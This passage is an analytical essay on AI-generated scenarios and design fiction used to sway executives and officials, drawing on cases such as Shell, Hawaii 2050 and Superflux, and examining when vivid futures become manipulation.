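# AI-Generated Futures and the Manipulation of Decision Makers

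## What AI-generated futures are and how they reach decision makers

An AI-generated future is a story, image, film, mock document or simulation of a possible future made wholly or partly with generative AI, software that produces text, pictures and video on request. Consultants, strategy teams, campaigners and government units show this material to decision makers, meaning executives, board members, legislators and officials who choose on behalf of other people. Each piece has a sponsor, the person or body that commissions it and may gain from the decision. The practice raises the old question of when an emotional appeal helps people judge well and when it manipulates them.

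Researchers at the University of New South Wales describe a case in which AI turned an Australian manufacturer's bland supply-chain scenarios into a vivid account of a year-long blockade. The executives then invested in local sourcing.

The executives invested after reading the blockade story, but the story may not have caused the investment. They may already have been leaning towards local suppliers, and only a comparison with similar executives who read the bland version could show whether the story made a difference. An assessment of the case also depends on who chose a blockade rather than a flood or a collapse in prices, whether anyone said how likely it was, whether less dramatic possibilities got the same treatment, and whether the sponsor wanted local sourcing before the work began. Whether the money was well spent is a separate question, because a precaution against a blockade can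 be sensible even if the blockade never comes.

### The forms such futures take

A scenario describes how events might unfold but is not a forecast. One common method combines two big uncertainties to produce four scenarios. The British Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* gives an example in which the United Kingdom either leads or follows in innovation while other nations are either open or closed. The planner then asks how a policy would fare in each scenario.

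Strategic foresight is the broader practice of studying several possible futures in an organised way to inform present decisions. Governments do a good deal of it. The *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers officials 25 hypothetical disruptions for 2030 to 2050, with a warning that they are not predictions.

Design fiction means making objects, documents or films that look as if they come from an imagined world, to provoke thought about that world. An example is a safety leaflet for a household robot that nobody has built. The made-up object is called a simulated artifact, and it can be a front page, a memo, a product or a recording. For the manufacturer, it might have been a newspaper from day 200 of the blockade.

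An experiential future is a scenario staged so that people meet it through their senses instead of reading about it. The futurist Stuart Candy, in a thesis excerpted in Libarynth's *The Futures Of Everyday Life*, allows any medium, including image, artifact and performance, and calls the result foresight practice, design work and political action at once. *Ethnographic Experiential Futures* (Candy, 2017) describes a political example from Hawaii around 2007, when Candy and his colleague Jake Dunagan mailed cards from the future to community leaders' homes and left future objects in local shops for people to find. Making these materials without AI took designers, printing and time, which limited how much anyone could produce.

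AI has made material about possible futures easier to produce. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint paper with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, two-thirds of whom already used AI in their work. Of those users, 63% developed scenarios with it, and some described preparing visualisations for their leadership at short notice. Only 27% said their organisations had formal ethical guidelines. The respondents came from three professional networks, so the figures describe keen practitioners more than the whole field, and they are more than a year old. British departments can also commission futures work instead of producing it themselves. The Government Office for Science, whose toolkit also covers experiential techniques, says they can choose from 35 approved suppliers.

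### From a list of trends to a decision

Published descriptions of two procedures are detailed enough to follow. One procedure is the Oxford scenario method. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Fazer, a Finnish food and confectionery maker, and Unum Limited, a British provider of employee insurance. In this method, a useful scenario is "plausible, not probable", so the planner helps executives imagine more of what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

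The other is FutureSlam, a workshop format that the World Economic Forum's *Why organizations need to experience the future* presented in May 2026. It builds on the Scenario Game, a card exercise from the Bavarian Foresight Institute and armasuisse, the Swiss federal office for defence procurement.

FutureSlam starts from a list of trends, so whoever compiles the list has already decided much of what the scenarios will cover. The makers of the Scenario Game supply 11 technology trends and 14 megatrends, which are large, slow changes such as climate change (Schwarz and Kleine, 2025, *How interactive 'Scenario Game' helps navigate uncertainty and develop foresight*). According to the user guide, armasuisse's *AnticipaTech Scenario Game*, the facilitator narrows the choice further in versions that take up to 90 minutes by fixing the topic, time horizon and trend cards beforehand. Participants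 choose these only in the version that takes half a day or more. The shortest version also drops the stage at which teams rework their scenario as a story of growth, collapse, discipline or transformation, so each team builds only one future.

The Oxford planners begin instead with what they call the ghost scenario, the unspoken picture of the future that a company's current strategy assumes. The manufacturer's was presumably that the ships would keep arriving. At Fazer, the planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions, and agreed with the management team on three or four to focus on. At Unum, the strategy director selected two, and senior management gave final approval. In both cases, executives helped choose which of their own beliefs the exercise would challenge. This gives some protection against a sponsor with an agenda, but not against an agenda the executives share.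 It also lets executives exclude the assumption they find most uncomfortable.

The next step is to develop a plot. Unum brought together its own specialists, representatives of a public affairs consultancy and an executive who had recently worked for a close competitor. Groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and mapped a chain of events that could plausibly lead to a given outcome by 2040. The strategy team merged overlapping maps and sharpened the contrasts. A language model then wrote narratives describing what life in Britain might look and feel like. Fazer's planners asked their model to make a description "more captivating". They also asked it for arguments against the future's plausibility, and outside experts reviewed the results.

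A Swedish workshop gives an unusually clear view of how much is left to the model at this point, because the researchers published both the prompts and the output. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås who were planning the city's recycling system. The managers picked trends from a grid. While they listened to a presentation, the facilitator entered their picks into ChatGPT, which drafted two scenarios.

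One list contained a neutral line: producers and private entities manage most recyclable resources and waste. In the finished scenario they had taken over, "leading to a lack of coordination and efficiency". The other list gave the same job to the public sector, and there the text credited public management with more efficient and sustainable use of resources. Neither judgement appears in the printed prompts. For a municipal company deciding how much of the waste business to keep, this is close to the heart of the matter, and it arrived as scenery. The managers were not helpless. Persson and colleagues report that the model treated some trends as good news that participants had thought bad, and that the mismatch started a discussion. But the managers had chosen the trends themselves a few hours earlier at most. Someone who met only the finished text would have had much less to compare it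 with. (The workshop used an old model, ChatGPT 3.5. A newer one may write better prose, but it still has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.)

Making a picture or film of a scenario involves more choices than describing it on a card. A film about job losses needs a street, weather and faces, which either the person writing the prompt or the model will supply. Unum's strategy team made a three-minute AI-generated video for each of four scenarios, including the ghost scenario, the future the executives already expected. That was a good decision because it gave the familiar future the same production values as the alarming ones. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time for producing narratives and videos by 40% at Unum and 50% at Fazer, and say that without AI the companies would not have had video and images at all.

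FutureSlam instead has groups build scenarios on their own first. An AI agent then produces its own images of the future from the same trends, and participants can see where the AI's images differ from their scenarios. Agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, because both worked from one list of trends. It therefore probably should not build much trust in the process, though the World Economic Forum article notes that it can build some. After the comparison, improvising actors turn the scenarios into scenes with characters and a human conflict, and 90 minutes in, the participants watch their future as a simulated news broadcast.

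The organiser of a session also controls the order of the material, who else is in the room and how much time there is for objections. Unum's executives saw their scenarios in March 2025. Ramírez and colleagues call the videos a powerful engagement tool and say that they reduced the risk of misinterpretation compared with text, but report no test of this. The manuscript version, *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, shows that two of the four authors worked for the companies in question. The evidence for FutureSlam is even weaker, consisting of what participants said after an event for about 30 people in Stuttgart in January 2026.

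Some organisers openly see lowering participants' guard as an advantage. The notice for Media Evolution's January 2026 workshop, *Preparing for Unthinkable Futures through Social Simulations*, promises an immersive method that helps "bypass our natural resistance to uncomfortable possibilities". A policy brief from DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, recommends games for policymakers partly because people in an unguarded setting are more open to risky ideas. This may be a benefit, since an official who refuses to think about a pandemic is not reasoning well. But the same resistance also protects people from sales pitches, so a method that weakens it to help them accept unwelcome truths will tend to make them easier to sell to as well.

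The material can also reach colleagues who were not at the workshop and did not hear the group argue about which trends to use. FutureSlam's organisers suggest turning workshop scenarios into press releases set in the future, AI-generated videos and podcasts for use inside the company.

The decision is the last step. Unum's strategy team owed its board a preliminary draft of the 2030 strategy in May, and the executives used the scenarios to look for risks and opportunities in it. At Fazer, each business had to set out the key topics it would need to address under every scenario. Only the decision makers formally choose at this stage, but they rely on a picture of the future that a facilitator, a strategy team and a model have built over months.

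The Oxford rule matters most at this last step. Suppose, with invented figures, that local sourcing costs the manufacturer $10 million and would save it $200 million in a year-long blockade. Leaving other benefits aside, the investment breaks even when the chance of a blockade is 10/200, or 5%. A film meant to show a plausible future, not a probable one, doesn't provide this probability, yet executives who invest because of it are acting as if the chance were at least 5%. Ramírez and colleagues hold that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty, and scenario planners usually look for a strategy that works tolerably well in every future they have considered. This approach is reasonable when the executives have seen several futures made with equal care, but it works much less well when one future gets a film and the others get only a paragraph each.

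### Five kinds of influence

A head of procurement at such a manufacturer might want the board to approve local sourcing, and could seek that approval in several ways.

Persuasion is any intentional, non-coercive attempt to change what someone believes or does. One example is showing a board what the last port closure cost and arguing that the next could be worse. The definition deliberately covers both honest and dishonest methods, so calling something persuasive neither praises nor condemns it.

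Nudging changes how options are arranged without removing any of them. For example, a purchasing form can make a local supplier the default and require buyers who prefer an overseas one to tick a box.

Coercion works by threat or force, and it is the only one of these methods that isn't a form of persuasion. For example, she tells the directors that anyone who votes no will be off the board by spring.

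Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. For example, someone deceives a board by telling it that the shipping figures in a film come from the navy, knowing that a language model made them up.

Manipulation is influence that wrongs its target by the way it works. Suppose a woman presenting a film to a group of directors knows that one of them lost a brother at sea. She opens the film with a drowning sailor, expecting him to be too shaken to ask about costs. Most people would call that manipulation, though not all for the same reason. Some would point to her hidden motive. Others would point to the director's distress, which would impair his judgement just as much if she had told him her plan beforehand.

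### The people who never see the film

When a decision maker misjudges a film about the future, the consequences fall on people who never saw it and so couldn't allow for the effect of its music or ask who had paid for it. A private person who buys a year's supply of tinned food after a frightening film has mostly spent his own money. But if the manufacturer's executives overreact to the film's blockade, workers at the overseas suppliers lose orders and customers may pay more. If the executives dismiss it and the blockade happens, their own employees are out of work.

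These decisions can affect many people. Unum insures more than 2.8 million people in Britain, and Ramírez and colleagues list no policyholders among the participants in its workshop. The ten managers in Borås were preparing a strategy for a whole city's household waste. An executive can agree to sit through an upsetting simulation, but that agreement doesn't cover the policyholders' interests. Decision makers also cannot simply give up a clear head, as someone might at the cinema, because others rely partly on it.

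The same fact is also a reason not to leave emotion out. People who depend on a decision can suffer just as badly if an executive read about a danger, understood every word and felt nothing. So the duty to absent people doesn't by itself favor either the bland report or the film. There are three views on where manipulation begins. One is that feeling a future is part of understanding it, so a vivid depiction of the blockade can give executives knowledge that the bland scenario left out. Another is that manipulation begins with concealment, so the film may be as moving as its makers like if they are open about what it is and what they want from it. A third is that manipulation begins when reasoning is impaired, so even a fully disclosed film manipulates the executives if it leaves them less able to weigh the blockade against everything else that might happen.

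## The case that leaders must feel a future to understand it

The view that feeling a future is part of understanding it is much older than generative AI. It grew out of the frustration of writing careful reports for senior people and seeing nothing happen. Pierre Wack had that experience at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where he directed scenario planning from 1971 to 1981. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, partly to win the attention of its most senior executives.

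### Water on a stone

In the early 1970s Wack's team showed Shell's top managers four scenarios for the oil business. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that the scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but did not help the managers at all. They combined uncertainties that everyone already knew about, such as slower growth or higher taxes in the producing countries. The managers were used to risk from regularly deciding whether to put $5 million or $50 million into exploratory drilling, but they could base those decisions on geology, and the scenarios gave them nothing comparable to reason with.

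So the planners studied the producing countries one at a time and asked what each would do in its own interest. No country had both plenty of oil and a use for all the money it would bring. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran would start running down its reserves and would want higher prices instead of higher output. Wack adds that Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's place. A sharp rise in the oil price now looked close to certain.

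In September 1972 the planners presented this to top management as one family of scenarios, alongside a second in which supply kept up with demand. They built the second family mainly to show how much had to go right. One of its scenarios required three very unlikely things to happen at once. First, every oil region had to yield enough new reserves, and Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. Second, the producing countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted, even though inflation would then erode the proceeds. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity anywhere. Executives who had been planning for business as usual could now see what their plans assumed.

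That got top management's attention. The next tier of managers sat through unusually long meetings and seemed appreciative. Over the following months, though, the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

Wack argued that managers choose among the options their own picture of the world allows, so a report that doesn't change that picture will be "like water on a stone", however good it is. In 1973 Shell's planners tried to change the picture instead of trying to produce a good document. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They told the exploration managers that Shell was about to lose most of its concessions, and told the refiners and marketers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

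Wack says this worked, but the evidence is unclear. The Arab oil embargo began that October, and he concedes that it convinced any managers who still had doubts. It would presumably have convinced them without any scenarios, so the planners can claim only a head start and a shared vocabulary. Shell didn't solve the problem for good, either. According to strategy+business, most companies that make scenarios, including Shell, struggle to turn them into real decisions.

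Wack also says very little about emotion. He used charts, national accounts, a metaphor and an argument that the conventional forecast depended on several miracles. He required scenarios to rest on a sound analysis of reality before they tried to change anyone's assumptions, and he left managers to build the new picture themselves. His account supports the claim that information alone often fails to move people, but it doesn't show that an executive has to see, hear or smell the future.

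### Props from worlds that do not exist

That further step came from science fiction and design. Bruce Sterling, a science-fiction writer, is usually credited with the term design fiction. He said in a 2006 speech that society was caught between a terrible future and a wonderful one and had no words yet for the ways out. He expected a fight, with "people trying to steer, or condemn other people, toward one future or another". Stuart Candy quotes the speech at the start of the 2010 thesis that Libarynth hosts.

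The designer Julian Bleecker popularised design fiction in a 2009 essay. Voss, Revell and Pickard (2015), in *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population*, explain that nobody has to show that the made-up objects could work, because their purpose is to suggest the story around them. Viewers who see a shop that repairs household robots work out for themselves that ordinary families own robots, that the robots break, and that somebody earns a living fixing them.

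The film *Minority Report* (2002) did the same with a computer that people control by gesture. Voss and colleagues note that technology companies sometimes hire science-fiction consultants to produce such things, which can serve as marketing for technologies nobody has built. Companies that wanted to sell technology were therefore using much the same technique as designers who wanted to criticise it.

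Candy and Jake Dunagan extended the practice from single objects to whole staged situations. Candy's reason is what he calls the experiential gulf, the difference between how people picture an event beforehand and what it is like to be there. Better forecasting would not close this gulf. The manufacturer's executives could read every fact about a coming blockade and still not know what the ninth month would be like.

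Candy noticed the gulf at a lecture in October 2008. The architect Edward Mazria showed aerial pictures of American coastal cities, with blue water laid over the blocks that a metre or more of sea-level rise would flood. Candy found them fairly mild. Then Mazria showed a newspaper photograph of Galveston, Texas, where Hurricane Ike had just stripped rows of houses to their foundations, and it stunned Candy.

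### Why a dry report is not neutral

The practitioners' main argument starts from the claim that people decide partly by gut feeling and decide badly without it. Candy relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had lost particular emotional capacities and could no longer make reasoned decisions well. In Damasio's account, gut feelings mark some options as worth attention, so people don't have to work through every possibility. Fear draws attention to danger in this way, but a harm that is decades away or presented as figures causes very little fear. The psychologist Elke Weber concluded that the public may need emotionally engaging information to worry enough about global warming to act.

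The downsides of acting need no dramatising. If the head of procurement proposes local sourcing, the directors can easily picture a bigger bill, an awkward call to a supplier of twenty years and worse results in the spring, because they have been through such things before. They know the blockade only as a line in a table. Even if a report describes both in the same flat prose, the directors will give more weight to the downsides they can picture, so in practice the neutral report favours carrying on as before.

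Candy's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its emissions scenarios, published in 2000, reached policymakers as dry prose and charts covering a century, with one remark about how hard the world of 2100 was to imagine. The panel had also left out the "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the literature. That choice may have been defensible, but it can only have made the century look calmer.

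The argument is right that every way of presenting a future affects its audience, but Candy's own reaction in the lecture hall is a reason to doubt that a vivid presentation brings people closer to giving that future the right weight. The flooded cities stood for a century of damage along a whole coast, while the photograph showed what one storm had done to one small city in a day. Candy remarks that perhaps the photograph should have moved him less. His reaction seems to have depended on how real the picture was, and hardly at all on how much harm it represented.

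Other research Candy cites also points both ways. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that people are poor at predicting their own feelings because they leave out details that will matter and add others that never happen. A staged future can supply missing details, but almost none of the details it supplies will happen either. Candy acknowledges that each added detail makes the exact story less likely even as it makes it more believable. Gilbert adds that people often dread things that turn out not to be so bad. A frightening film would presumably make that error worse.

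So the argument needs an estimate, made outside the experience, of how much weight the harm deserves, and its supporters do not always provide one. Wack had one because his team had worked through oil supply country by country before anyone used the image of rapids. Candy comes close to dropping the requirement when he suggests that people could deliberately reprogram their gut feelings so that they feel aversion to activities that worsen climate change. Many readers will be comfortable with that example but might be less comfortable if an oil company did the reprogramming.

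### Four rooms in a pineapple cannery

In late 2005 the Hawaii state legislature asked the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies, where Candy and Dunagan worked, to help start a public discussion about sustainability up to 2050. About 530 people came to the opening event in August 2006 at a former pineapple cannery in Honolulu, where the team had dressed four rooms as four versions of Hawaii in 2050.

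The designers started with the same four broad types of future that the Scenario Game uses: growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. They wrote a history for each that ran from 2006 to 2050. Then they looked for a single occasion in that world that an audience could walk into and that would fit into half an hour. Finally, they designed the things people would see and hold.

The collapse room depicted a future in which military rule had followed a worldwide economic breakdown. Visitors played refugees from drowning Pacific atolls at a citizenship ceremony, where they were to receive citizenship cards and swear allegiance to a puppet monarchy. Guards in aloha-print uniforms that looked at first like ordinary camouflage ushered them into rows and showed them a ten-minute propaganda film.

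Ordinary detail of this kind helps the audience infer a whole world from the fragment that can be built, because people infer best from what is familiar. Most visitors have stood in line while an official handled their papers, so they can spend the half hour on what is strange about this line.

In the growth room, two corporations were running for governor and took questions from the audience. Visitors to the discipline room sat on artificial grass and learned about making clothes from hemp, because a lottery had picked them for compulsory training. In the transformation room, staff in white coats offered unmodified humans gills, wings or a tail. The designers put drawbacks into the futures that people tended to like. Discipline had proved the most popular of the four types among Hawaii's residents, so they made its training compulsory. Growth came with nuclear power, gambling and government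 by corporation. Candy says the aim was to "hand their assumptions back to them".

All this was done with skill, but the claims about its effect are weaker. Voss and colleagues write that 92% of attendees found the experience thought-provoking and a spur to action. The survey results reproduced in Candy's thesis show that only 287 of the 530 attendees filled in the form. Of these, 264 agreed, which is 92% of respondents but only about half of attendees. Candy also regrets that the question combined provoking thought with motivating action, because the answers can't be separated.

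The same form also asked about the day's ordinary speakers. Roughly 94% of those who answered agreed that the talks had given them new information and perspectives, almost exactly the share who approved of the staged rooms. The rooms did better on strong agreement, by about 60% to 55%. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but it gives little reason to think that the actors and props achieved something the talks could not. Candy found the discussions afterwards exceptionally lively. They may well have been, but he was one of the organisers, and the form recorded only what people thought at the end of the day.

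### Bottled air for ministers

Superflux, a London design studio, had a more powerful audience than Hawaii's, which was largely interested citizens. Its *The Future Energy Lab* (2017) describes a commission from the United Arab Emirates' Ministry of Energy and Prime Minister's Office for an event attended by the Prime Minister, senior officials and heads of utilities. Participants went through five future worlds built around a model city, while a screen tracked costs, carbon emissions and a happiness index for each.

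In the world called Business As Usual, the country kept burning fossil fuels. Superflux made samples of that world's air for 2020, 2028 and 2034. It used climate and emissions projections to estimate the most likely mix of particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone. Superflux calls the result noxious and says even a small amount was impossible to inhale.

That is a strange thing to say about a forecast of city air, since residents would have to breathe it all day. Superflux gives no concentrations, so we can't tell from its account whether the mixture matched the projections or was made stronger for effect. Smell is a poor guide to the danger in any case, since carbon monoxide is odorless.

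Superflux says the work produced immediate insights for the country's National Energy Strategy 2050, which the government announced soon afterwards with plans to invest $163 billion in renewables. But a strategy that large, announced so soon, was presumably well advanced before the event, and the officials may have wanted a dramatic way to present a decision they had largely made. No outside account supports the claim of influence, and the later record of the region's air is little evidence for it. Bardsley (2025), in *Tougher emissions standards for vehicles credited but still much room for improvement*, reports satellite measurements from 2003 to 2023 in which nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide first rose and then fell in parts of the Middle East. One of the scientists attributes the fall partly to Emirati rules on air quality and vehicles from the mid-2010s, at least some of which probably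 came before the event.

The stated purpose has also shifted. In 2017 Superflux described a way to test the consequences of several energy futures. In an interview for TED's *How to re-spark your imagination* (2024), its co-founder Anab Jain introduces the same case by asking listeners to imagine trying to get ministers to invest heavily in renewable energy, and says that the polluted air conveyed what no amount of data can. A minister taking part would want to know whether the aim was to test options or to win an investment. On the view that manipulation begins with concealment, a great deal depends on whether anyone told the ministers.

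*Can Speculative Evidence Inform Decision Making?* (Jain, 2017) calls objects like these "speculative evidence". But it also quotes Brendan Clarke, a philosopher of medicine, who says that data become evidence when they stand in a testing relationship with a hypothesis. The bottled air doesn't meet that definition. It illustrated the projections for 2034 but did not test them, since it would have smelled the same whether they were right or wrong.

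The Emirates remain enthusiastic about the method. Dubai Future Forum's *DFF2025 Key Insight Report* (2026) calls for experiential approaches to help people understand what is at stake.

### What British workshops learned from missing rain

The British government tried a less dramatic version in a project on the ageing population. Voss, Revell and Pickard made six images of life in 2040 for the Government Office for Science and Policy Lab, a government unit that tries out new ways of making policy. They used the images in workshops on work in Swansea, services in Leicester and transport in Manchester, and believed this was the first active use of speculative design in British policymaking.

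The images were deliberately not very futuristic. One participant thought the robot repair shop looked much like the shops in Swansea that sell fridges and washing machines. The organisers explained that the images were not predictions, then used coloured cards to ask what people liked and disliked, how the scene made them feel, and what they would change in their own lives or want others to change. The cards helped people get past their first reaction. A younger participant saw a block of serviced flats as a prison, while a retired one thought it would be a nice place to downsize to.

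The most useful findings were accidental. The designers had left people out of the pictures to avoid stereotypes, and every group complained that the scenes looked empty, unfriendly or even sinister. Convincing rain is hard to render, so the scenes set in the north of England were dry, and some participants wondered what this implied about climate change. The exercise asks people to treat everything in an invented world as a clue, but they can't tell whether a detail reflects a considered judgement, a shortcut in the artwork, or something an AI model filled in.

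Voss and colleagues were assessing their own workshops, which they thought went extremely well. Many of the participants were over 60 or retired and held no office. But Voss and colleagues are frank about what went wrong, so their report is a better guide to the method than Superflux's success story.

### Who chooses the future that everyone else must feel

The main objection from within design and futures studies is about authorship more than emotion. A designer, a consultant or whoever is paying usually picks the future that everyone else will feel. Jain makes a version of this point in the TED interview, saying that everyone has imagination but only some people's becomes part of the grand narrative. *Design and Futures* (Candy and Potter, 2019) collects several contributions on the subject, including an article by Ramia Mazé on the politics of designing visions of the future and a manifesto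 for decolonising design. Vivid material makes the problem more serious, because a minister who has just recoiled from a sample of air is in a poor position to suggest that the exercise should have presented a different future.

One answer is to begin with the people who would have to live in the future being shown. In the same collection, Candy and Kelly Kornet describe Kornet's project on places like Chemical Valley, a district near Sarnia, Ontario, that has 40% of Canada's petrochemical industry and the country's worst air. Kornet, who grew up nearby, interviewed environmental activists about the futures they expected, hoped for and feared. She then made objects from those futures, including traces of the industrial accident they worried about, and exhibited them in Toronto. Her interviewees already lived with bad air, whereas in the Emirates a London studio had decided what it would be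 like. But Kornet still chose whom to interview, and workers at the plants might have feared a closure more than an accident.

The more common answer is to show several rival futures, which is now close to a rule of the profession. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) argues that scenarios are neither predictions nor preferences and that managers should consider several of them. The notice for Jain (2026), in *Rewilding Our Imaginations*, likewise promises many possible futures rather than one. Participants seem to want this too. The Leicester group, which had a single image, discussed it in more depth than the others but would have liked a second for comparison. In Manchester, people saw two versions of the same transport system, one under public control and one under private, so they could tell which features came with each.

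Showing decision makers several futures does protect them, but the number of futures is little evidence that the presentation is balanced. Wack presented many, and he designed some to destroy the managers' faith in business as usual. By 1973 his team regarded the disruption as certain and the alternatives as illusions, which they called "phantom" scenarios. The phantoms had a legitimate use, because Shell could work out from them how much it would regret its preparations if the crisis came five or fifteen years late. But the team's certainty is hard to reconcile with the later rule that scenarios are not predictions. Shell's planners had made a prediction, and the most famous success in the history of scenario planning consisted largely of getting managers to believe it. They had good reasons and were right, but a sponsor with the same confidence and worse analysis could give executives a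 package that looked just as balanced.

The ministers in the Emirates also had five futures to compare, but the objects used to present them were not equally powerful. Business As Usual came with air nobody could stand to breathe, while another future came with a souvenir model of a high-speed train to London. The futures in Hawaii got more equal treatment, because every room got half an hour and the attractive futures included drawbacks. Each person still saw only two of the four, and Candy later wondered whether the order had affected their opinions.

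### When the picture drops an idea

Rival futures are little help if ideas disappear while people are still making them. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*. At a science museum in Japan in September 2025, 31 people, some of them primary-school children, formed eight groups and imagined future cities with digital signs. Facilitators turned each group's discussion into a prompt and showed the group the resulting image, repeating this two to four times within half an hour.

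The images did open up discussion. One group had suggested putting displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails. When its members saw these ideas together in one street, they disliked the place. One said there was almost nothing natural left, and another said they would not want to go there. A third changed their mind and proposed removing the signs from the city, so that each person would see only the information they wanted. This is a strong example for the practitioners, because the group understood its own proposal better after seeing it.

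In another group the opposite happened. Three of the five members wanted signs that would help in a disaster, such as by showing where to evacuate or giving news of missing people, and the facilitator put this into the prompt. The image showed mostly roads, which had been one member's idea. The conversation moved on to lanes and road markings, though nobody had argued against the disaster signs or decided to drop them. The member who had suggested roads became central to the conversation. Another member asked whether the park they had discussed was somewhere else, and said nothing more in the recordings.

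Across the groups, people spent more time refining how the city looked than discussing who would use the signs, what information the signs would carry or how to power them. A board working with pictures of a blockade could overlook its insurance terms or its suppliers' credit in the same way, and all four of its scenarios might then omit them.

Kubota and colleagues had no comparison groups working without images, so the facilitators, or the ordinary drift of a short conversation, may explain part of the pattern. The researchers also ran the groups themselves, and the lead author had formed an early impression that images narrow discussion, though the team then tried to check it against the records. The museum visitors had no strategy to approve, and managers with money at stake might hold on to their concerns more firmly. The team suggests pausing before each new image to ask which concerns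 are missing from the current one. A facilitator who has kept the group's first list of ideas could do that in a few minutes.

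## The view that manipulation begins with deception or concealment

Nobody at the Japanese museum meant to drop the disaster signs from the picture. A sponsor who disliked the signs could have secretly removed them, and the group would have seen the same picture. If manipulation begins with concealment, only the sponsor would have manipulated the group.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) presents an influential version of this view, defining manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The paper is about targeted advertising and apps, but its definition is general.

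### Influence that people cannot see

One of their examples is the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late shifts will earn more commission. She can offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who refuses. The threat is much worse than the argument, but in each case the staff know what she is doing and decide with that in mind. If she is bluffing and has no power to sack anyone, she is manipulating them, because they are deciding about a situation she has made up.

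On this account, the target's awareness of the influence matters more than whether it is good for them. Suppose a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade superb martinis in front of her, and she gives in. Other friends, who want her to stay sober and know she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, although they got her to do what she agrees was right. She could see the martinis and weigh the temptation, but she didn't know about the plan behind the articles, so she couldn't take it into account.

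Hidden influence usually exploits a weakness in how the target decides, such as a bias, a fear, a sense of guilt or a lack of information. It does not have to exploit a weakness to count as manipulation, but aiming it at one person's particular weaknesses makes it more worrying. The influence does have to be deliberately hidden and to affect how the target decides. Outsiders can rarely establish that effect, so Susser and colleagues mostly judge practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people.

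The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. When a government puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers already assume, correctly, that health officials are trying to put them off smoking with facts and disgust. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials in the hope of moving people from smoking to drinking, the public would have good reason to feel manipulated, even though the pictures would be the same and the health facts just as true.

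This answer sets a reasonable limit on disclosure. A sponsor only has to correct the assumptions that people rely on. A director watching a film about a blockade needs to know if a local supplier paid for the film, but she doesn't need an explanation of why slow music is sad.

### What a sponsor can hide

A sponsor can hide at least five things about an AI-generated future: that it is invented, that AI made it, who paid for it, which versions the sponsor discarded, and that someone tailored it to the viewer.

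Executives will seldom mistake a whole future for fact, since a newspaper dated 2031 is obviously invented. They are more likely to misjudge which details are real. Someone who knows the blockade is made up may still believe the film's figure for weekly ship arrivals, much as readers of a historical novel tend to trust the dates of the battles.

Hiding the use of AI matters most when viewers would assume that an expert chose the details. In the Swedish recycling workshop, ChatGPT added a judgement that private control led to poor coordination. A manager would give that line some weight if they thought a waste economist had written it, but would ask for evidence if they knew it came from ChatGPT. Hiding the use of AI hardly matters if the model only drew the lampposts. And if executives come to assume that every such film is AI-made, not disclosing it will conceal very little.

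The cigarette example involves hidden payment. A sponsor can also give its name but hide its purpose, and it is still unclear whether that happened with the bottled air in the Emirates.

Discarded versions are easier to overlook. A sponsor could generate forty accounts of a blockade, try them on colleagues and show the board the one that upset people most. Every sentence in it might be plausible, but the directors would probably assume it was typical, when it was the most upsetting of the forty. Websites already choose their wording in a similar way, by showing different versions to different groups and measuring the response. One sentence explaining how the sponsor chose the account would help the directors much more than seeing all forty drafts.

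Susser and colleagues worry most about tailoring. They discuss a leaked Facebook document which, according to an Australian newspaper in 2017, described how the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. If it had, Susser and colleagues would call the practice unquestionably manipulative, because few teenagers would have known why an advertisement appeared at that moment. They are more lenient about Uber's messages telling drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of a round figure. Drivers could see what the company was trying to do. They would be less lenient if Uber had secretly matched the figure to a driver's unpaid bills.

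A board is a small audience whose members often have public biographies, so tailoring a film to them would not be hard. A sponsor could set the worst scene in the finance director's home town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Alan Strudler, who counts it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. By that standard, the choice of town is probably manipulative if the sponsor would be reluctant to explain it to the finance director.

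### The drones that never flew

Designers have argued about concealing that something is made up for longer than strategy teams have, because their fictional objects work by looking real. In *Design Fiction*, Coulton, Lindley and Akmal (2016) ask whether trying to be plausible leads to deception, and two of them had already fooled some of their colleagues.

In 2015 Joseph Lindley and Paul Coulton, of Lancaster University, submitted a paper called *Game of Drones* to a conference on games and computing. It described a fictional trial in a small British city as if it had taken place. Retired police officers and members of the armed forces piloted drones remotely through a game-like screen, and scored points for catching people who parked illegally or let their dogs foul the streets. The keywords at the top included "design fiction", and the conclusion admitted that the project was invented.

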